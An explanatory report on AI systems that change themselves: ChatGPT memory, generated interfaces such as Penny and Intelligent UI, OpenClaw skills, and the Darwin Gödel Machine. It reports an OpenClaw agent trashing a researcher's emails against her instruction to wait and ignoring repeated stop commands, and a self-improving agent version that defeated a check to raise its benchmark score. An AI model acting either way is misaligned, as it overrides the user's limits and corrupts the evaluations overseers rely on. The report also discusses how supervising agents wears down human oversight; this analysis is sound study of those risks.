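A user who pins an old version avoids new faults but also misses repairs. Pinning the earlier GPT-4o would have spared users the flattering update of April 2025, but anyone who had pinned that update would have kept it after OpenAI withdrew it for everyone else.

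A company can also limit the disruption by applying a change only to new arrangements. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default permission for new connections to health data in ChatGPT. Unless users had chosen a different setting for their plugins, ChatGPT could use the data when relevant without asking each time, although it would still ask before sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to someone. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking. The new default did not apply to existing connections, so people who had set ChatGPT to ask first could still expect it to. In April, by contrast, the bill-paying assistant changed what "Approve" meant for someone who had been pressing it for months.

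### A memory that updates itself

ChatGPT's behaviour can change even if the model stays the same, because ChatGPT also draws on what it remembers about each user. It used to keep a list of separate "saved memories". These often went out of date or contradicted each other, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. For example, the list might include both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

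On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a memory that updates itself, starting with paying users in the United States. ChatGPT now decides which details matter. OpenAI said it would notify each user in ChatGPT when the new memory became available to them, so this change was easier to spot than the GPT-4o update. After that, ChatGPT automatically revises the user's memories as it learns more.

The new memory is more accurate on average. Techlomedia's *ChatGPT gets smarter memory and a new page* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3%. These averages don't show how many facts the old memory recalled and the new one misses. If OpenAI asked both systems the same recall questions, the new one failed on 17.2% of them, and the old one might have answered all of those correctly. Compatibility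 could therefore be anywhere from about 75% to 100%.

Users can review what ChatGPT remembers about them on a summary page and fix errors by typing a correction or highlighting the wrong text. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the main controls and their limits.

| What the user wants to do | Control | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| See what ChatGPT remembers | Memory summary | Leaves out some details and sources that ChatGPT can use |
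| See what influenced an answer | "Sources" below the answer | May not show everything that influenced it |
| Stop ChatGPT from bringing something up | "Don't mention this again" | Reduces mentions, but keeps the original chat, file or email |
| Erase the summary | "Delete and turn off memory" | Keeps past chats, which ChatGPT may use to create new memories if the user turns memory back on |
| Remove a fact completely | Delete it everywhere it appears, including chats, files and connected apps | Can take time, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days |

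This is a large improvement on the hidden record behind Microsoft Office 2000's menus, and it largely follows Maes's rule of making such records available to users. But users still can't easily trace or reverse a particular change. OpenAI lists version history as a control that some users have for the older saved memories, but doesn't list it for the new summary. A user who finds a mistake in the summary can correct it, but may not be able to find out when it appeared or what it replaced. Users who prefer the older list can switch back to it where OpenAI offers the option.

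Suppose the runner's ankle heals in August, but they never tell ChatGPT. In September they ask for a weekend exercise plan, and ChatGPT suggests swimming. The suggestion is sensible, so the runner may not realise that it is based on an old injury. "Sources" might list the chat about the ankle, if the runner checks it. They could also ask the same question in a temporary chat, which by default doesn't use memory. ChatGPT's answers vary, so one comparison proves little. But if temporary chats keep suggesting a long run and ordinary ones keep suggesting swimming, the runner has reason to check what ChatGPT remembers about the ankle.

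## Penny and ChatGPT's Intelligent UI: screens written by a model during use

The updates to ChatGPT changed its answers but not its interface. A language model can also write the interface itself, including new buttons and the code that runs when someone presses them. Programs could generate interfaces long before language models existed, and studies of one such program, SUPPLE, provided some of the strongest evidence that adapting an interface can help people.

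### SUPPLE: finding the interface that takes the least effort

Krzysztof Gajos and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington introduced SUPPLE in 2004. Developers list the information that the program and its user need to exchange, such as the number of copies to print, instead of drawing screens. SUPPLE combines this list with the screen size, the available controls (such as sliders and menus) and a record of typical use. It then chooses and arranges the controls, and decides which to put in separate tabs or windows.

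Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation*, treat this as an optimisation problem. SUPPLE gives each possible interface a cost and finds the cheapest one that fits the device, in less than two seconds even for complex programs. The developer can define the cost in different ways, for example by how far an interface departs from the user's preferences. If the aim is to save effort, a simple version of the cost is the total time that typical use would take:

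*C* = *n*₁*t*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂ + …

Here *n* is how often the user performs an action, and *t* is the estimated time that the action takes with this interface.

A later version, SUPPLE++, estimates these times for each person. The user takes a single test of their speed and accuracy with a mouse or other device, and SUPPLE++ uses the results to build a statistical model of their abilities.

Suppose a print window has two possible layouts. The compact one uses small buttons to fit everything on one screen, and typical use takes 10 clicks. The roomy one has large buttons but needs a second tab, so typical use takes 14 clicks.

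| User | Time per click | Compact layout | Roomy layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a steady hand | 1 second (small buttons), 0.8 seconds (large) | 10 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Has impaired dexterity | 6 seconds (small), 2 seconds (large) | 60 seconds | 28 seconds |

SUPPLE++ would give the first user the compact layout and the second user the roomy one. A designer choosing one layout for everyone would probably choose the compact one, since most users have steady hands.

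Gajos and his colleagues tested SUPPLE++ with 11 people who had motor impairments. They were 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with the generated interfaces than with the manufacturers' standard ones. They also strongly preferred them and found them much less tiring. One participant, an IT consultant, moved a trackball with his chin and typed with a wand attached to his head. He was the slowest with the standard interfaces, but SUPPLE++ closed nearly half the gap between him and the able-bodied participants.

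These gains probably help with oversight too, although the experiment didn't test this. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, someone who needs a minute to reach a "Cancel" button has less causal power than someone who needs two seconds.

SUPPLE++ avoids most of the problems of self-modifying interfaces because it adapts an interface to someone once, then normally leaves it the same until that person asks for a change. Users can also overrule SUPPLE's choices. For example, they can right-click a menu and ask for a slider instead, and SUPPLE will treat the request as a constraint the next time it generates the interface.

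SUPPLE also works only with the functions that the developer listed. It can move "Cancel" to another tab, but it can't change what the button does. Like Office's short menus, though, it can make rarely used controls hard to reach. If "Cancel" never appears in the record of typical use, *n* is 0 for that action, and SUPPLE gives no weight to the time it takes to reach the button.

### How Penny writes a screen

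Penny, a prototype banking application from Google, can add functions that its developers never listed. Its users type requests into a box labelled "Ask AI". Arora, Vivekananda and colleagues, in *Self-Evolving Systems*, give the example of a user who asks for a limit on subscription spending and a widget to track it. Their design handles such a request in five steps:

1. **Intent recognition:** A language model interprets the request, taking into account the state of the application and data such as account balances. It produces a short structured description of the interface the user needs.
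2. **Fast loop:** Penny searches a library of components that developers have already checked, looking for one whose description is close in meaning to the request.
3. **Slow loop:** If nothing in the library fits, a second model writes the code for a new component.
4. **Validation:** A program checks the new code for syntax errors and blocks calls to services that the code has no permission to use. Another language model looks for malicious requests and unsafe output.
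5. **Display:** Penny adds the component to the screen but keeps some landmarks, such as the page header and main navigation, where they were. Arora and colleagues call this visual anchoring. Penny also stores account data separately from the screen, so that a new layout can't change a balance or lose a transaction.

Parts of this design may not have been built yet when the researchers tested the prototype. For instance, they write that a model "will be used" to check for malicious requests.

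The safeguards protect the account data and help the user stay oriented, but they don't ensure that the user understands the new component. Suppose the widget shows "$60 of $100 spent", and the user assumes that the bank will refuse any subscription payment that takes the total above $100. If the limit only triggers a warning, those payments will go through. The account data would still be correct, and the widget would still pass validation because its code has no syntax errors and makes only permitted calls.

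Visual anchoring fits the adaptive toolbar experiments, in which people did well when the original buttons stayed in place. But Penny changed a landmark in one demonstration. When a user asked for more space to view the charts, it rewrote the layout so that the main navigation could collapse into a menu. The change was unlikely to confuse the user, who had prompted it. Still, Arora and colleagues cite the navigation as an example of an "immutable" element, and the model was evidently able to change it. A bank that wanted "Freeze card" to stay in view would need a rule that the model can't override, even at a user's request.

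Arora and colleagues consider the slow loop safe enough to use because recent models make so few errors. They rely on *Generative UI* (2026), by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, another Google team, which found errors in 60% of the pages from an older, smaller model and in none of the pages from Gemini 3. This is a large improvement, but the test used at most 192 prompts. If the team tested each prompt once, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a bank that generated a million components would have about 15,000 faulty ones. Leviathan and colleagues warn that errors in the code still occur occasionally. An error count also wouldn't include the spending widget, which works exactly as its code specifies.

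### A 30-point lead over a weak opponent

Arora and colleagues compared Penny with a fixed version of the same banking application. They recruited 72 people who used digital banking at least every two days. Each participant tried both versions, and about half started with Penny. Participants worked remotely on their own laptops and uploaded a screenshot after each task to show they had finished it.

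After using each version, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements about how easy a system is to use. Each answer is worth 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score out of 100. The benchmark for an average product is 68.

| | Fixed version | Penny |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Average score | 53.96 | 84.38 |
| Median score | 52.5 | 90 |
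| Standard deviation | 26.47 | 17.76 |

The 30-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. Arora and colleagues conclude that fixed interfaces are "no longer sufficient" for complex modern work.

However, the fixed version was a weak baseline. It lacked a high-contrast theme, which some users wanted, and a chart comparing one year's spending with another's. A bank could add both without having a model write anything. The fixed version also scored 14 points below the benchmark, so Penny's lead over an average product might have been about half as large.

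Penny also let people type what they wanted, while users of the fixed version had to find it through menus. To set a spending limit, they had to find the right settings page, then the right category, and enter the amount. A fixed application with a chat box that opened the right page might have produced much of the same improvement. Measuring how much the generated components contributed would have required a third version with the chat box and all the features, but no code written during use.

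The results include only people who completed every task in both versions, and Arora and colleagues don't report how many others they excluded. The exclusions could have favoured either version, since they would remove anyone who gave up because Penny produced a broken widget as well as anyone who gave up on the fixed version.

We would learn little about oversight even from a fair comparison of usability, because the researchers neither asked participants to predict what a new control would do nor planted a mistake for them to catch. The screenshots show that the spending widget appeared, but not whether participants knew what would happen when they reached the limit. Arora and colleagues list task efficiency and user trust among the things they analysed, but they report only usability scores.

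One of the ten statements on the questionnaire is about inconsistency, but it doesn't measure predictability over time because each participant used Penny in a single session. Participants could notice if two parts of the screen didn't match, but not whether the screen would look or work the same way the following week.

Most of the changes in the published examples also began with a request from the user. People asked for the comparison chart, the spending widget, the collapsible navigation and the high-contrast theme. The exception was a "Smart Tips" panel, which Penny added after a user said they were trying to be better with their finances. The study is therefore better evidence about changes that users ask for than about changes that a system makes without being asked. The menu experiments found that the two differ, but the questionnaire gave one score for all nine tasks together.

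Arora and colleagues argue that traditional software forces users to learn how the system works, whereas Penny learns how the user thinks. This is a good description of how people find things in Penny, since a customer who wants to limit their subscriptions doesn't need to know whether the bank files this under "Budget" or "Settings". But once Penny has built a widget, the customer has to learn what it does. The widget may be unlike anyone else's, and they can't look it up in a help page or ask a friend who uses the same bank.

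Some of Penny's screens would probably make an account easier to oversee. In the fixed version, customers who wanted to compare their spending in 2024 and 2025 had to switch between the two years and remember the figures. Penny plotted both years on one chart, where an unusually expensive month would stand out. The high-contrast theme would help a customer who had forgotten their glasses read the screen and check what was on it.

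Arora and colleagues acknowledge that interfaces like Penny can make users feel out of control, because people rely on remembering where things are. They call for longer studies to find out whether people come to trust software that builds itself or become anxious about its lack of permanence. A second session, a week after the first, could also measure how well participants predict what the interface will do. Penny could write the spending widget again from the same request. Before participants touched it, the researchers could ask them what would happen if they took out another $50 subscription, then compare their answers with what the widget did.

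### People like generated interfaces, but less so for their own questions

Leviathan and colleagues compared generated interfaces with ordinary chatbot answers. Their system writes an entire web page in response to a prompt. The model can search the web and generate images, and separate programs fix common faults in its code. An early prototype's instructions, about 3,000 words long, required the model to build an interactive application even for a question as simple as "What's the time?" and to support every factual claim with search results.

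Leviathan and colleagues used 92 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 100 requests for information that they chose themselves. Two people rated each pair of results, choosing the one they preferred or neither. The researchers generated all the pages in advance, so the raters didn't have the usual wait of a minute or two.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a system developed at Stanford University that drafts several interfaces for each question, writes its own criteria for judging them, and revises the best one until it scores at least 90 out of 100 or has been through five rounds. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, wrote 100 test questions, and three people compared the answers to each. In a separate study, 76 people each supplied five questions of the sort they normally ask a chatbot and judged the answers themselves.

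| Study | Generated interface compared with | Preferred the generated interface | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues, LMArena prompts | Formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| | Page by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Leviathan and colleagues, requests for information | Formatted text | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| | Page by a human expert | 30.0% | 55.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, test questions | Chat with Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% |
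| | Chat with GPT-4o | 69% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, people's own questions | Chat | 50.8% | 41.1% |

Freelance web developers spent three to five hours on each page and charged $100 to $130 for it. Half the time on the LMArena prompts, raters found the model's page at least as good as the developer's.

People were much less enthusiastic when they asked their own questions. This may be because the test questions included many tasks that suit an interactive tool, such as visualising a company's sales data. In that study, the generated interface won 93.8% of comparisons on data analysis but only 50% on advanced AI and machine learning. People's own questions were more often personal or emotional. They also knew what they wanted to find out, so an attractive layout may have impressed them less. Preferences varied widely between participants, with about 30% preferring the generated interface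 for at least four of their five questions and 18% preferring chat for at least four.

The comparison with Claude also put chat at somewhat of a disadvantage. Claude 3.7 added an interactive element or document to 26% of its answers, but Chen and colleagues removed these before showing the text to the raters.

These preferences don't show that the information was correct. One of Leviathan and colleagues' prompts asks whether 897 is prime. It isn't (897 = 3 × 13 × 23), but a rater who hadn't worked this out might prefer a page with colourful blocks of numbers to a line of text, even if the page gave the wrong answer.

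A polished layout may make people less likely to check the content. In Chen and colleagues' study, 86.5% of the people whose comments mentioned credibility or professionalism preferred the generated interface. One said it offered sounder advice, although many acknowledged that both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to presentation. They didn't measure whether people checked the generated pages less carefully, so the study gives a reason to test for an effect on oversight but doesn't show one.

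Before it writes any code, their system drafts a state diagram for each component, and these diagrams could help with oversight. Diagrams of this kind can reveal a mismatch between how a cruise control works and how its driver believes it works. Chen and colleagues use them to produce better interfaces and don't check them against users' beliefs. But if a system kept its old diagrams, a program could compare a new version of a component with the one the user already knew and point out what had changed. The program would also have to confirm that the code followed the diagram.

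### Generated tools in Google Search

Google added generated interfaces to AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, in 2025. At first, only Pro and Ultra subscribers could use the interactive visuals. In June 2026, Google said that everyone would get them free that summer (McNeal, 2026, *AI Mode in Google Search will soon let everyone build interactive diagrams*). In August, Google began adding generated interfaces to AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with ordinary search results (Southern, 2026, *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*).

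AI Overviews can now contain interactive tools that compete with those on other websites. *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) notes that generated interfaces often beat the top search result in Google's tests. In Leviathan and colleagues' study, raters preferred the generated page to the top result in 90% of comparisons for LMArena prompts and 73.5% for information requests.

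Raters in those tests each chose which of two results they preferred, so the tests couldn't measure how having many users helps ordinary websites get their errors fixed. Thousands of people may use the same mortgage calculator on a bank's website. If it leaves out a fee, one of them may notice and complain, and the bank can correct it for everyone. A calculator that a model writes for a single search may have only one user, and if that person doesn't notice a missing fee, nobody else can report it.

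Google could recover some of this advantage by keeping the tools its model writes and reusing the ones people have checked. Penny's fast loop similarly looks for a tested component before it writes a new one.

### ChatGPT's Intelligent UI

OpenAI began rolling out Intelligent UI to paying ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026, and to free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan the next day. The feature lets ChatGPT include diagrams, forms, side-by-side comparisons, calculators and games in its answers. ChatGPT determines when to use them, and still answers simple questions in text.

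Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, describes everyday examples that OpenAI used to demonstrate the feature to journalists. When a user asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle, ChatGPT drew the main parts and let the user click for more detail. It also produced a lamb roast recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests.

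ChatGPT builds these answers from a library of components that OpenAI has prepared. This should make them more predictable than pages a model writes from scratch, since a checklist or a slider can work the same way in every answer. The model still selects the components and their content, so a slider could set the number of guests in one answer and the annual return on an investment in another.

Users can ask for a more interactive answer at any time and can choose a simpler style on the web, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026). Digital Matters found no separate setting for company administrators to turn Intelligent UI off for their staff. Because the tools look finished and official, Digital Matters also advises staff to check the arithmetic before using a result in a budget or board paper.

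The reasoning level also affects the format, because ChatGPT's Pro reasoning option uses a different model that doesn't support Intelligent UI. A subscriber who selects Pro for a difficult question about their pension will get a text answer, even if an easier question a minute earlier produced a calculator.

On the same day, OpenAI also changed ChatGPT so that it can begin its answer while it is still thinking or searching, then add what it finds without another prompt. People can start reading sooner and stop ChatGPT early if it has misunderstood the question.

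But people may also act on an answer before it is complete. Suppose someone asks whether a used car is reliable. ChatGPT first says that the engine has a good record, and the user messages the seller to agree a price. Half a minute later, ChatGPT adds that the manufacturer has recalled the car because of faulty brakes. Every sentence in the answer is accurate, but the user mistook the first part for the whole answer.

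This is a form of mode confusion, with "still searching" and "finished" as the two modes. A small progress indicator might not prevent it, since the pilots in the MIT simulator overlooked an accurate label while concentrating on landing. A clearer design would show at the top of the answer what ChatGPT hasn't checked yet, with a line such as "Still looking for safety recalls". It could also mark later additions, so that someone who has read the first paragraph knows where to look.

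### Asking for the same calculator twice

One of OpenAI's examples of Intelligent UI is a retirement savings calculator. Suppose a user plans to save $500 a month for 30 years and expects a return of 5% a year. They ask ChatGPT for a calculator, enter these figures, and get a projected balance of about $416,000. A month later, they ask for a calculator in a new chat, enter the same figures, and get about $230,000.

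Both calculators could be right. The first shows how many dollars will be in the account, and the second shows what those dollars would buy at today's prices if inflation is 2% a year. If both label the result "Savings at retirement", the user has no obvious way to tell which is which. They may conclude that they need to save almost twice as much, or that they can save less if they see the calculators in the opposite order.

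The user can't rely on ChatGPT to bring back the first calculator. Some components, such as checklists, keep their contents when the user reloads a chat, but Digital Matters reports that they don't carry over to other chats. ChatGPT might write an identical calculator the second time, but the user would have to check whether it had.

No one knows how often generated tools change in this way, or how often users notice. Arora, Leviathan, Chen and their colleagues didn't bring people back to a generated tool after a break, ask for the same tool twice to see whether it behaved the same way, or plant errors to see who caught them. Leviathan and colleagues found that they could give their pages a consistent style by specifying colours and fonts in the instructions. But two calculators that look alike can still use different formulas, and the resemblance could make the difference harder to spot.

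A generated calculator is easier to test than a paragraph of advice, because the user can try a case with a known answer. If the user sets the return to 0%, the total should equal what they paid in, which is $500 × 360 months, or $180,000. The first calculator would show that amount, but the second would show about $99,000, so the user would know that it was subtracting something. ChatGPT could make this test unnecessary by printing the formula and its assumptions beneath the result.

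## OpenClaw and the Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own tools

A calculator that ChatGPT generates for one answer stays in that chat. Some agents save the tools they write, then reuse and revise them for weeks, and their users may never look at the code.

### How an agent makes a tool

Suppose an assistant has access to someone's email. It might make a tool like this:

1. Three Fridays in a row, the user asks the assistant to clear old newsletters out of the inbox.
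2. The assistant writes instructions for the job, with a short program that finds newsletters more than 30 days old and archives them.
3. It names the tool "tidy-inbox", adds the description "Clears old messages from the inbox", and saves everything in a folder.
4. The next Friday, it finds "tidy-inbox" in its list of tools and asks for permission to run it. The user chooses "Always allow".

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It calls this kind of saved tool a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Creating skills*, each skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and instructions. OpenClaw watches these files for changes by default, so an edited skill can replace the old one without anyone reinstalling it.

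The assistant's standing instructions are text files too. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university research group's page about the agents it runs, explains that an agent can read, edit and extend these files, and that OpenClaw puts some of them into the prompt every time the agent responds. An agent can therefore change its own rules as well as its tools.

A month later, the user complains that the inbox is still full, and the assistant edits "tidy-inbox".

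| | Version the user approved | Version after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name | tidy-inbox | tidy-inbox |
| Description | Clears old messages from the inbox | Clears old messages from the inbox |
| Messages it looks for | Newsletters over 30 days old | All automated messages over 7 days old |
| What it does with them | Archives them | Deletes them |
| Permission | Always allow | Always allow |

The new version deletes receipts and flight confirmations, but the user still expects it to archive newsletters. Rereading the description wouldn't reveal the change, because it fits both versions. The text on the April payment form at least described the new arrangement correctly.

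Permission can also pass from one tool to another with the same name. OpenClaw users can limit an agent to a list of skills, such as "github" and "weather". The list identifies skills by name, but OpenClaw chooses between copies of a skill by file location, and a copy in the agent's own workspace takes precedence over the bundled one. If an agent saved its own "weather" skill there, a user who had allowed the original would have allowed the replacement too. Skills that an agent has learned for itself bypass these lists, and OpenClaw tells users to archive any they want to hide.

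A user's approvals can even carry over to a different assistant. Nous Research, which makes an assistant called Hermes Agent, has a migration tool that copies a user's OpenClaw skills and adds the commands the user approved in OpenClaw to Hermes's list of allowed commands. This saves the user from approving the commands again. But the user approved them after seeing how OpenClaw used them, and Hermes may use them differently.

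### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are usually impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes their coding agent, which edits its own tools, instructions and way of working, but not its underlying language model.

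Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version tries 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

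The system chooses parents at random, but not with equal chances. Each version's chance is proportional to a weight:

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks the version solved, and *n* is how many of its children can edit code. With no children, a version that solved half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solved 20% gets about 0.05. Once the better version has nine children that can edit code, its weight also falls to 0.05. So the search keeps returning to weaker versions that have few such children.

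After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best human-designed, open-source agent with results checked by the SWE-bench team scored 51% on the same tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only about half the new versions could still edit code.

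Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it missing. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent's ancestry helps explain why the archive mattered. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped build the system, reports that some weaker ancestors had features that later led to large gains. In a side experiment, one version raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault. The researchers found this by reading the recorded changes.

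The record also shows that one tool changed while keeping its name. The original agent's "editor" tool could show a whole file or overwrite it. One version of the agent let the tool show selected lines. A later version removed the overwrite command and added one that replaces a single passage, but only if that passage appears exactly once in the file. Many of the later versions descended from this one.

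The new "editor" is less likely to wipe out a file by mistake, so someone who had approved the original would have had little to fear from it. The change to "tidy-inbox" made that tool riskier. Users can't tell from a tool's name which kind of change has happened.

Another improvement made the agent retry, for up to three attempts in total, if its answer was empty or changed only test files. Before each new attempt, it reset the project's code to its original state. This was harmless on the benchmark, where nobody else was using the files. If a programmer had been working in the same folder, the reset could have erased their changes, and the benchmark score would not have reflected the loss. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the problems the company has met in two years of this work.

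Zhang and colleagues also tested the improved agents with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19% for the original agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run scored 36.8% on Polyglot with the same model, against 35.6% for the original. The researchers conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, but the first result supports this much better than the second. A tool that worked well for a user may therefore stop being useful when a company updates the model, even if nobody edits the tool.

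The researchers ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits, and it could not change the archive or how the system picked parents. The experiment therefore gives an unusually complete record of what changed. But because no one depended on the agent's tools for their own work, it gives no evidence about whether users could have kept up with the changes.

### What later agents have achieved

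Later agents score much higher, partly because they use better language models. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems. All three started with an agent that solved 60% of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method raised this to 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a version partly by how well its descendants perform, raised it to 88.3%.

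Ren and colleagues' own method, ELITE, reached 85.6% without testing any new version on a coding task along the way. It came within two tasks of the best score and took less than a third of the time. ELITE makes several separate changes to the same parent, then has the language model read the code and combine the changes that fit together. Simple automatic checks confirm that the result runs. When the researchers removed the checks that each change worked as a program, performance collapsed.

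Self-modification takes fewer resources with ELITE, so people may use it more often. ELITE also means a new version can go into use before anyone has seen how it performs on real work. The same kind of model that wrote the changes also assesses whether two of them are compatible.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that proposes improvements, and the agent couldn't edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Its agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. They improved about as much at coding as the earlier system, and also got better at designing rewards for training simulated robots and at predicting which research papers a conference would accept. Their accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The original agent scored zero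 only because it didn't answer in the required format. The researchers note that the underlying models and the tests stayed fixed, and that their results don't yet show improvement that speeds itself up.

Other systems have made similar gains. SICA, from about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on 50 SWE-bench problems from 17% to 53% and created its own tools for editing and searching code, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a more recent system that scored 93.3% on Polyglot with a fairly small open model.

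Live-SWE-agent is the closest of these to a self-modifying interface. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as the first software agent that keeps evolving while it works, mostly by changing its tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine finishes its changes before anyone needs to use the result, but an agent like Live-SWE-agent may change its tools while a programmer is supervising it.

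### How OpenClaw deleted a safety researcher's emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

The agent began running commands to move emails to the trash. One command covered every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she ran to the computer hosting OpenClaw and shut it down.

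How much damage the agent did is less clear. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent failures, reports that it had "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails by then. But the command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them recoverable for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent tried to delete emails. The story had grown by March, when Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher telling a technology conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

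Yue blamed compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, OpenClaw replaces part of it with a shorter version. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also said that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Before the incident, she had removed every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive. She thought she might have missed something, but said she hadn't worked that part out.

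| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent had rewritten its skills or instruction files | None in Yue's account or the screenshot. She had edited the files herself |
| Compaction removed the instruction to wait | Yue's explanation, which fits the timing. She didn't publish the shortened text |
| A leftover instruction told the agent to be proactive | Yue thought this was possible but hadn't confirmed it |
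| Messages from the phone didn't stop the agent | The screenshot. This explains why it deleted so much, but not why it started |

The lost instruction is the most likely cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. Forgetting to wait for approval doesn't explain why the agent decided to delete hundreds of emails when asked for suggestions. A leftover line about being proactive might explain that. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the messages Yue sent after it started deleting. OpenClaw may have held new messages until the agent finished what it was doing, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.

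OpenClaw had shortened its own working instructions during use, and this changed how the agent behaved. Nobody has shown that the agent rewrote a tool, so the incident is a case of self-modification only in a broader sense. It is an especially awkward case because nobody intended the change and nothing on Yue's screen showed it, so she still believed that the agent would ask first.

Weeks of success with the test inbox couldn't have corrected that belief, because the inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction. Degani had likewise learned nothing about his cruise control from driving ten miles at 60 mph.

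Afterwards, the agent apologized to Yue and told her it had saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get her approval before acting. This was the only deliberate self-modification in the incident. The saved rule was better than an instruction in a long chat, but the agent could still edit it, and the rule would not stop an email command from running. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission to read her email but not to move or delete it, the lost instruction would have done no harm.

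### Do agents make their supervisors worse?

Many users will do less than Yue, who tested her assistant first, gave it a clear rule and noticed the problem quickly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents makes people worse at it over time.

Developers can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so someone has to watch it work. That person is usually the user, who also wants to get the job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. After enough routine requests, people stop looking closely at what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

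Users also get less practice at the task, so they become less able to recognise a bad step. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. As a system becomes able to do more, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, training will produce more plans like these. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

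The paper draws on a wide range of existing studies and reports no new experiment. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity while doing so. These studies are good evidence that people rely too much on AI systems, but weaker evidence that supervising an agent erodes someone's ability to supervise, since many of them looked at chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation.

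One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions, whereas search engines give people pages to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The point about speed is particularly strong for agents that edit their own tools, because a user can adapt to a tool like "tidy-inbox" only if it stays the same for long enough.

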